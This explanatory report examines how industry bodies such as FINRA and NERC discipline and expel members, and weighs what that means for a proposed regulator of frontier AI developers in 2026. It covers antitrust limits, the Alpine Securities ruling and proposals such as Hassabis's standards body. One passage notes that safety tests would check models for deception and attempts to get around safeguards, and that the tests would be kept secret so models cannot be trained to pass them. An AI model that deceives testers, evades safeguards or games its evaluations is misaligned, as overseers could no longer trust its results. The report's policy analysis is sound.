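# Enforcement by industry bodies against frontier AI developers: escalating sanctions and co-regulation

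## What co-regulation is and where frontier AI stood in December 2026

Many industries police themselves, at least in part. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and auditors answer to private bodies that write detailed rules, inspect firms and punish those that break the rules. The heaviest punishment is removal from a membership list or register, which in some industries forces a firm to close.

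In 2026 several AI companies and US officials proposed a body of this kind for frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Their usual example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US securities brokers. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a FINRA-style regulator, and argued that its effectiveness would depend on design choices already being made. Three questions are relevant to those choices: how such bodies enforce their rules, whether raising sanctions step by step works on a handful of very large firms, and what happened when other industries tried the arrangement.

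### Who writes the rules, and who can overrule them

People use "self-regulation" for anything from a trade association's code of conduct to FINRA. These arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who checks that firms follow them, who punishes violations, and who can overrule the result.

In self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules and no public authority has power over the process. American film ratings work this way. In co-regulation, an industry body writes or enforces the rules while a public authority approves them, supervises the body or can replace it. FINRA is an example, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. In public regulation, the state writes and enforces the rules itself, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors.

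| | Film ratings (self-regulation) | FINRA (co-regulation) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (public regulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The film studios' association, with the cinema owners | FINRA; the SEC approves most changes | The commission, under statutes |
| Who checks | The association's rating board | FINRA's examiners; the SEC can also inspect | The commission's inspectors |
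| Who punishes | The association, which can withdraw a rating | FINRA's disciplinary panels | The commission |
| Who can overrule | Nobody outside the industry, short of an ordinary lawsuit | The SEC, then the federal courts | The federal courts and Congress |

An industry can have more than one kind of regulation at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees US nuclear operators, which also run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

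The term "self-regulatory organisation" (SRO) can mislead. US law applies it to FINRA, and it covers any industry body with power to make rules for its members and discipline them. An SRO can therefore belong to either of the first two classes, depending on whether it has a backstop, meaning a public authority or law that acts when the industry body fails or a firm defies it. FINRA's backstop is the SEC, which can reverse FINRA's penalties and bring its own case against a broker.

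People have compared some AI plans to FINRA even though the plans lack an equivalent of the SEC. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. But according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the three companies intended to create it on their own, without government oversight. That would be self-regulation, despite the comparison to FINRA. An earlier proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, was closer to co-regulation. He wanted the US government to back the body, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organization, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

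### The sanctions, from mildest to heaviest

Names and procedures differ between industries, but the range of penalties is fairly standard.

1. **Private warning.** The body writes to the firm and tells nobody else. The letter costs nothing by itself, but it starts a record, and the firm can't plead ignorance when inspectors find the same fault again.
2. **Published finding.** Now customers, investors, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it too. How much it hurts depends on them. A firm whose customers have nowhere else to go may well shrug it off.
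3. **Fine.** The pain depends on the firm's means and on what it gained from the breach, and a sum that would ruin a small broker is trivial to Google. A private body may also have trouble collecting. Unless a law or contract makes the debt enforceable, a firm pays because it wants to stay a member.
4. **Conditions on business.** The firm carries on, but under restrictions: it might have to stop taking a certain kind of client or admit an outside monitor. For an AI developer, the equivalent could be holding back a model until an external auditor (an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety practices against a standard) has passed it. Delay is expensive when rivals keep releasing models.
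5. **Suspension.** The firm stops some or all of its trade for a set period. Its wages and data-centre bills continue, and customers who move to a rival in the meantime may stay there.
6. **De-registration.** The body removes the firm from a register or membership on which its right, or its practical ability, to trade depends. Where the dependence is real, this ends the business. It also ends most of the body's hold over the firm, which has nothing further to lose there.

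Unless a law backs them, fines, conditions and suspensions all depend on the threat of de-registration. A member that doesn't mind leaving can refuse to pay, ignore the conditions and keep trading while suspended.

The best-known account of how to use such a range is the enforcement pyramid, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The pyramid stacks sanctions from persuasion at the bottom to removal from business at the top. Wider layers represent sanctions used more often, so persuasion and warnings are common and removal is rare. The regulator normally starts at the bottom. It escalates, or moves up the pyramid, when a firm continues its breaches or commits more serious ones, and it eases off when the firm complies. Ayres and Braithwaite thought the mild sanctions would work better if firms believed that the regulator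 could reach the top.

### Why removal needs a register that firms need

Federal law requires almost every securities firm that deals with the American public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. By contrast, a developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, would lose its seat at some meetings but could keep selling its models.

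Some registers fall between these two because no law requires them but firms need them in practice. No US statute makes a studio submit a film for rating, but many cinemas won't show an unrated film, so a studio that wants a wide release submits its film.

A legislature could give a register of AI developers force by making membership a condition of selling a model. Government departments, insurers and large corporate customers could also give it force by declining to deal with non-members. A legislature could also offer members a safe harbour, which is legal protection for firms that follow an approved scheme. A firm would lose that protection if it left the register or was removed. Developers would take a greater risk if they agreed among themselves to cut off an offender, because competition law may forbid that as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with a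 firm.

The firm must also have no easy way around the register, a condition that brokers rarely test but AI companies might. A developer that loses its place in one country may still sell in another, and de-registration won't recall copies of a model it has already released for anyone to download.

### A handful of firms, and what they depend on

A register of frontier developers would be short under any plausible definition of "frontier". Six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, which leaves five. Microsoft, Mistral in France and several Chinese companies also train large models, so the exact count depends on the definition.

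FINRA, by contrast, oversees about three thousand firms, and it can expel one without most investors ever hearing of it. If a body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic expelled one of them, it would lose perhaps a third of its funding, and millions of people might have to find another AI supplier. Such a body would probably be reluctant to expel a founder and might never do it.

The firms are powerful, but they depend on others. To reach customers, they need market access, which is the legal and practical ability to sell a model in a country or to a class of customers. They need capital because they pay for data centres and training long before the resulting model earns anything. They also need compute access, which is the ability to buy or rent the chips and data centres used to train and run a model. Outsiders could apply pressure through any of these needs.

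The dependence is uneven, though. Google designs its own AI chips, owns data centres and can pay for training out of its advertising profits. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing capacity from other companies. Anthropic's suppliers include Google, which competes with it and owns part of it. A sanction that restricted compute would therefore affect some members much more than others, and in some cases a rival would carry it out.

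### The position in early December 2026

The White House accord of 29 September committed its signatories to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, writing the next day, took it as a sign that the US would stick to self-regulation. On 4 October President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, in charge of a task force on AI (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

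The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the companies (SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place). CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. These promises are more specific than the ones the companies made in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding", so any formal penalty for missing a deadline will have to come from outside the accord.

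Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing their own industry body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 4 December, no reports had appeared of its launch, or of any other operating industry body that could suspend or expel a frontier developer. The plan followed a stalled White House attempt at a public-private regulator, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. The plan also left the terms of membership open, so nobody could yet say what a developer would lose if removed. Meta may not join. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat.

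By the end of November, some of the companies were asking for legislation instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, lists his suggestions to Congress: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, which would supply the backstop that the planned industry body lacks.

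David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would end up serving the firms they bind. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models can't. 李 reports that some people in the industry have the same worry about the planned authority, especially for developers who release their models openly. The objection is serious for any register with real force, because the more a firm needs to be on it, the more the cost of qualifying shuts newcomers out. A high capability threshold would spare most small developers, but it would also miss the dangers that safety advocates see in smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

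Congress had passed none of the bills before it, but several states had acted. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models and, if necessary, order a model off the EU market.

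Australia plans to do the same. On 10 November its government announced mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator to enforce them. This would be public regulation that uses access to the Australian market as leverage, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies it would cover. The same month, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't yet clear how anyone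 will enforce the commitments.

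## How a private body disciplines and expels a member: rulebooks and court rulings

FINRA can close a brokerage by expelling it, because Section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a registered broker from dealing in most securities unless it belongs to a registered securities association or trades only on exchanges of which it is a member. FINRA is the only registered association open to an ordinary stockbroker. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, contrasts this with public companies, which can choose among sets of rules by choosing which exchange to list on.

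Expulsion also makes it hard for a firm to join another SRO, such as a stock exchange. Under section 3(a)(39) of the Act, expulsion by one SRO is a "statutory disqualification", which allows the others to refuse the firm membership.

Under the Act, FINRA must bring specific charges, notify the member firm, hear its defence and keep a record before imposing a penalty. It must then report the penalty to the SEC.

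### The case of Alpine Securities

Alpine, a small brokerage in Salt Lake City that handled trades in very cheap shares, went through much of this procedure and then sued FINRA over it.

A case often starts with a routine examination. FINRA's examiners visit every firm every few years, and riskier firms more often. Rule 8210 lets them demand documents and testimony, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership for that alone. If the examiners find a minor fault, they may send a private warning called a "cautionary action letter". FINRA doesn't count the letter as formal discipline, but its staff can bring it up if the fault recurs.

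More serious matters go to FINRA's enforcement department. When its lawyers intend to bring charges, they normally tell the firm which ones and invite a written reply, a step known as a Wells notice. Most firms settle at about this stage. They sign a letter accepting FINRA's findings without admitting or denying them, agreeing to a stated penalty, and giving up the right to a hearing and an appeal.

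These early exchanges are confidential, so the public record of Alpine's case begins with the complaint FINRA's lawyers filed in 2019. They accused Alpine of taking customers' money and securities and of charging unreasonable fees. Alpine had replaced a $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly fee.

A hearing panel tried the case. FINRA's panels consist of a hearing officer and, normally, two people with industry experience. FINRA employs the hearing officer but keeps that person separate from its prosecutors. In March 2022 the panel ordered Alpine's expulsion, ordered it to repay customers about $2.3 million and issued a cease-and-desist order against the conduct.

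Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, which can raise or lower a penalty. The appeal put the expulsion on hold but left the cease-and-desist order in force, so Alpine kept trading under that order. In April 2023 FINRA's lawyers alleged that Alpine had violated the order thousands of times. They sought expulsion again, this time in an expedited proceeding that could have put Alpine out of business at once.

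If Alpine's first case had run its ordinary course, the firm could have asked the SEC to review the decision within 30 days of losing the internal appeal. The SEC decides for itself whether the firm did what FINRA found and whether that broke the rules. It can reduce a penalty that it considers excessive or oppressive, but it can't increase one. A firm that loses at the SEC has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals.

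Under FINRA's rules at the time, applying to the SEC for review automatically put a fine or suspension on hold until the SEC ruled, but it did not delay an expulsion. FINRA's heaviest penalty could therefore take effect before any public official had reviewed it.

### Repeat offenders and high-risk firms

FINRA's Rule 8310 allows censure, fines, suspension, expulsion, cease-and-desist orders and "any other fitting sanction". Panels can also suspend individual brokers or bar them from the industry. To keep penalties consistent, FINRA publishes guidelines that recommend a range for each common offence. Since 2022 the guidelines have set separate ranges for small and larger firms.

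Under the guidelines, panels should impose heavier sanctions on repeat offenders. A panel should consider whether the earlier misconduct resembles the new offence and whether the firm's record shows disregard for the rules or for investors. The guidelines do not set a number of offences that leads to expulsion, so a panel can expel a firm for a sufficiently grave first offence or fine a firm for its fifth.

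That approach depends on proving each new offence, which takes time. Alpine's hearing panel decided more than two years after the complaint. So FINRA also has rules that let it restrict a firm because of its record, without proving a new offence. Under Rule 4111, in force since 2022, FINRA counts each year the past and pending disciplinary events at each firm and among its brokers, as well as the number of brokers who came from expelled firms. It then compares the totals with thresholds for firms of that size. A firm that exceeds them gets one chance to cut staff to get back under them. If it stays over, it can argue that the totals are misleading. If FINRA disagrees, it can order the firm to set aside a cash deposit that it can't withdraw without permission, impose conditions on its business, or do both.

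Under an older measure, Rule 3170, a firm that hires too large a share of its brokers from expelled firms must record all its brokers' calls with customers. Both rules target brokers who leave an expelled firm and carry on as before at a new one, a pattern that researchers have studied statistically.

Rule 4111 might transfer to AI better than expulsion does, since it lets a regulator impose tighter controls on a worrying firm while the firm keeps serving customers. But its thresholds are based on the records of thousands of firms. A body with five or six members would have no comparable data for setting thresholds, and any threshold it chose would in effect single out a particular company.

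FINRA seldom expels member firms. According to its annual statistics, it expelled 24 firms, suspended 26 and levied about $174 million in fines in 2016. In 2018 it expelled 16 of roughly 3,600 members, suspended 23 and levied about $61 million. In the early 2020s it expelled only a handful of firms a year. At the 2018 rate, one developer would be expelled from a register of five AI developers about every 45 years. FINRA acts against individuals far more often. In 2018 it barred 386 and suspended 472.

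Even that may be too high, because the firms that FINRA expels are mostly small. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, about $70 million, on the trading app Robinhood over system outages, misleading information and careless approval of customers for options trading. Of that, $57 million was a fine, equal to about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year, and the rest went to customers. Robinhood kept its membership.

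### An industry body with no power to expel

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the electricity grid. It began as a voluntary association. After the blackout of August 2003 cut power to some 50 million people in the US and Canada, Congress made such standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

The 2005 law binds every user, owner and operator of the main US grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC. NERC keeps a register of these companies, but only to record which duties each one has. A utility's right to sell electricity comes from its state and federal licences, so NERC has no sanction comparable to expulsion. It can fine a utility and require it to fix a problem. The maximum fine was originally $1 million per violation per day and has risen with inflation to roughly $1.5 million. In 2019 NERC announced a $10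 million penalty for 127 violations, mostly of its cybersecurity standards. It withheld the company's name for security reasons, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and can review every penalty. NERC must file each penalty and the case record with FERC, and the penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after filing. FERC can also investigate and fine a utility itself. But FERC has less control over the rules than the SEC does. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given matter but can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate, whereas the SEC can add to or delete from an SRO's rules.

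NERC is a useful comparison because a regulator can't shut down a large utility without harming the customers it is trying to protect. Shutting down an AI developer whose models run inside hospitals and banks may soon cause similar harm. NERC doesn't need to expel utilities because the law makes its fines enforceable and doesn't let utilities opt out of its rules. A voluntary AI body would not have that legal backing for its fines, and its members could resign.

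### When expelling a competitor is a boycott

If AI developers set up their own body without a statute, it would count as an agreement among competitors under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, outright ("per se"), without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Firms found liable in a private suit pay three times the damage they caused.

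In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the Supreme Court considered a boycott organized by dress designers who wanted to stop rivals from copying their designs, which copyright law didn't protect. The Guild's members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and about 12,000 retailers signed up to the scheme. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to hear appeals, fined members who broke its rules and circulated a list of shops that members were not to supply. Its members made more than 60% of the dresses in the higher price range, so a shop on the list lost access to most of them.

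The Court held the scheme illegal. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments, and refused to weigh the harm of design piracy against the boycott. For an AI body, the nearest equivalent would be an agreement among members not to rent chips to or share data with a developer that fails a safety standard. AI safety would be a better reason for a boycott than protecting dress designs, but the 1941 ruling gives little reason to think that a good reason is enough.

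*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) dealt more directly with a private body acting as a regulator. Harold Silver, a nonmember broker in Dallas, relied on private telephone lines to member firms. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to cut the lines. It gave him no warning or hearing and wouldn't tell him why. The Court held that this would have been a plain group boycott if the Securities Exchange Act hadn't existed. The Act made exchanges responsible for policing their members' dealings, and it could excuse some conduct that the Sherman Act forbids, but only as far as necessary to make the Securities Exchange Act work. Cutting Silver off without notice or a hearing served no purpose of that Act, so the Exchange lost.

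The SEC could not then review that sort of decision, and the Court gave this as one reason for continuing to apply antitrust law. In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an opinion piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) recounts how Congress expanded the SEC's authority over exchange rules and discipline in 1975. Since then, courts have been much more willing to exempt an exchange's conduct from antitrust law when the SEC supervises it.

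In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing didn't by itself make a member's expulsion illegal, although after *Silver* it had seemed that a fair hearing might distinguish lawful expulsion from a boycott. Northwest, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, had expelled Pacific, which also sold wholesale, without a hearing or an explanation. Pacific claimed that its fellow members were punishing a competitor. The Court reasoned that no statute had given Northwest an exemption that it needed to earn by holding a hearing. A court should apply the rule of reason unless Northwest had market power or sole control of something a shop needs to compete.

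This creates a trade-off for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body can expel a developer with little legal risk while developers can do without membership. Once they need it, expulsion begins to resemble the exclusion from "an element essential to effective competition" that worried the Court. The expelled firm would be a direct rival of the firms that voted it out and would have plenty of money for lawyers. A majority-independent board, a written standard applied by outside auditors, and a hearing would help the body's defence, but none of these would exempt it from antitrust law.

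A government can shield an industry body from antitrust law, provided that it really supervises the body's decisions. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the board was a state agency, but practising dentists held six of its eight seats. It had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service that dentists sold at higher prices. State agencies can normally claim immunity from federal antitrust law, but the Supreme Court refused it here because active competitors controlled the board and no state official had reviewed the letters. The Court held that immunity requires a state supervisor who isn't a competitor, can veto or change a decision, and actually reviews its substance rather than merely having the power to do so.

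The dentists' case concerns state governments, so it would apply directly if, say, California gave an AI industry body power over who may sell models there. A federal body would instead rely on an antitrust exemption in the statute that created it, or on an implied exemption like the one stock exchanges now have. Either way, the body has only weak protection if the government does no more than sign its founding charter.

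### How much power Congress can hand over

A statute would solve the boycott problem, but the Constitution bars Congress from giving private parties unsupervised coercive power over an industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission approved them. The resulting rule, known as the private nondelegation doctrine, lets private bodies help regulate as long as they stay subordinate to a public authority.

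Alpine used this doctrine when it sued to stop FINRA's expedited proceeding. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* says Alpine argued that FINRA is either private and wields too much government power, or part of the government and its officers aren't properly appointed. The district court rejected both arguments. Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* explains that the court considered FINRA private, so the constitutional rules on appointments didn't apply, and found no unlawful delegation because the SEC can review everything FINRA decides.

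On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, partly disagreed. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024) reports that all three judges agreed to bar any expulsion before SEC review but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority. The majority reasoned that the SEC can order FINRA to repay a wrongful fine, but an expelled brokerage has to shut its securities business, and later review can't undo that, as the Yale Journal on Regulation summarises the point. If the SEC reviews an expulsion only after the firm has closed, the private body has in practice made the final decision.

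The ruling is narrow. Because the court granted a preliminary injunction, it found only that Alpine would probably win on this point. The law firm Stradley Ronon reads the ruling as covering only expedited decisions that seek expulsion, and as requiring FINRA to wait to expel a firm until the SEC has fully reviewed the merits or the time for seeking review has run out. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) reports that the court left the appointments question open and sent the case back to the district court. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the expedited proceeding altogether. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

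The reasoning seems hard to limit to expedited cases. Under the rules at the time, an expulsion that went through FINRA's full hearing and internal appeal would also have taken effect before the SEC ruled, unless the SEC delayed it. A firm expelled that way could make much the same argument as Alpine.

Other courts have been testing the doctrine's limits in a dispute over horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, make and enforce national rules under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it could investigate and punish people on its own and the FTC reviewed its actions only afterwards. Two other appeals courts had upheld the scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider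 in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided days earlier. That ruling upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company administers, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission makes the decisions.

None of this applies to a purely voluntary association. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic form a body by contract and later expel one of the three, no legislature has delegated any power, and the expelled firm's remedies lie in contract and competition law. The doctrine becomes relevant once a statute makes membership a condition of selling a model.

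A statutory AI body could recommend removing a developer from the register, but after *Alpine* it would be legally risky for the removal to take effect before a federal agency had reviewed it. When the member is a brokerage, waiting does little harm beyond what its customers suffer in the meantime, but if a developer had a dangerous model on the market, someone would need authority to act within days. One option, based on NERC's arrangement, is a short fixed window in which the public agency can intervene before a penalty takes effect. Frazier also wants statutory deadlines, along with rules on whether a model may stay in use under interim safeguards while the developer appeals. He would leave suspensions and exclusions to an agency or delay them until an agency has reviewed them.

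It's less clear whether courts would require review before a suspension takes effect. The D.C. Circuit treated expulsion differently from other penalties because its effects can't be reversed. A suspended broker can reopen and win back some clients, but a developer that has to withhold a new model for six months may find that its rivals have released two better ones, and no later ruling would restore its lead. Its lawyers could argue that in such a fast-moving market, suspension deserves the same prior review as expulsion. If a court agreed, the body could impose only warnings, published findings and fines on its own authority.

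Frazier thinks that such supervision defeats the purpose of an industry body, which is attractive because it can move faster than a federal agency. Each layer of review required by the Constitution makes it slower and more like an agency. He describes how the SEC's powers over securities SROs grew until federal officials increasingly determined the rules. That history is accurate, but it doesn't show that the arrangement failed. FINRA still conducts most examinations of brokers and brings most of the cases against them. Prior review matters only for sanctions that would close a firm, so it would delay perhaps a few cases in a decade.

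### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

AI companies are already in court over cooperation much looser than an industry body's. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

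The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint centres on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to pace itself and the heads of the other companies endorsed it the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior staff at several of the companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to each company doing so by itself.

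The Supreme Court has rejected a similar safety defence before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that "competition itself is unreasonable", and that the argument should be made to Congress. The AI companies can answer that shared testing standards leave them free to compete on price and quality, but that answer gets weaker the more an agreement concerns speed. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see coordinated pacing as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory protection for joint research only partly covers such agreements.

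The plaintiffs also face difficulties. They must show an actual agreement, and a chief executive's praise for a rival's essay isn't obviously a promise to do anything. They must also show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same Northern California court, dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers will face a similar question about whether better models would have been built without the alleged agreement.

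The case was still at an early stage in early December, and no ruling had appeared on whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would have been illegal. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

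The companies disagree about how much protection they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

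Officials have been unenthusiastic about the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called regulation combined with an exemption "moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports his remark alongside those of current and former antitrust officials of both parties, who think existing law already allows genuine safety work. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. Companies can also describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable reply would be useful, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

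Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement could cover a body that circulates reports of dangerous model behaviour. Mondaq notes that it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A body that suspended a developer would be deciding those matters for one of its members.

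The exemption that had moved furthest in Congress by September is similarly limited. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which a person familiar with the matter said had become part of the annual defence bill. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal their data. As described, the exemption would cover a developer's report to an industry body about a rival's dangerous model, but not the body's decision to expel that rival.

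## The bodies proposed for frontier AI and the sanctions they would hold

In June 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI, and more plans followed over the summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of the three developers broadly agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release, and that a body should be able to set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it considers too dangerous.

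The proposals cover discipline in much less detail. Thomas, who supports a FINRA-style body, calls enforcement the least developed part of such proposals. They don't specify who checks compliance, or what happens when a developer disputes a finding or ignores it.

### Hassabis's plan

Hassabis put forward the best-known plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A new standards body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. Models below the threshold, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

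The body would also write the safety tests. These would cover skills useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with anything involving national security. At first the body would consult the developers on its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

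Hassabis's plan has two stages. In the first, developers would voluntarily hand over models for review up to 30 days before release. A developer that refused, or that released a model the testers had criticised, would face no penalty. In the second stage, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis says this could "quickly follow" once the tests prove reliable, but he doesn't say who would judge their reliability.

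The second stage would give the body a serious sanction, though a milder one than expulsion from FINRA because it would apply to one model at a time. A developer whose new model failed could keep selling its old ones while it fixed the problem and tried again. Since failing a model wouldn't close the company, the sanction would be easier to use on a firm the size of Google.

But Hassabis proposes nothing between passing a model and blocking it. He doesn't mention fines, a penalty for misleading the testers, or a way for developers to appeal. If a dangerous flaw appears after release, developers would "work with" the body to fix it. The tests would also apply only to models that a developer wants to deploy in the US market. That could leave out a powerful model that the company uses only for its own research, which Thomas would test as well.

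Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He told Axios that developers would value the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. Prestige might persuade a developer to submit its first model, but it seems a weak reason to accept a bad result. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues on TechCentral, a South African technology site, that international standard-setters for banking and anti-money laundering succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion".

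The plan won unusually wide support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists the chief executives of Microsoft, Block and Box among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, but he wanted a precise timetable for making it mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

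### The Treasury's plan for a body under the SEC

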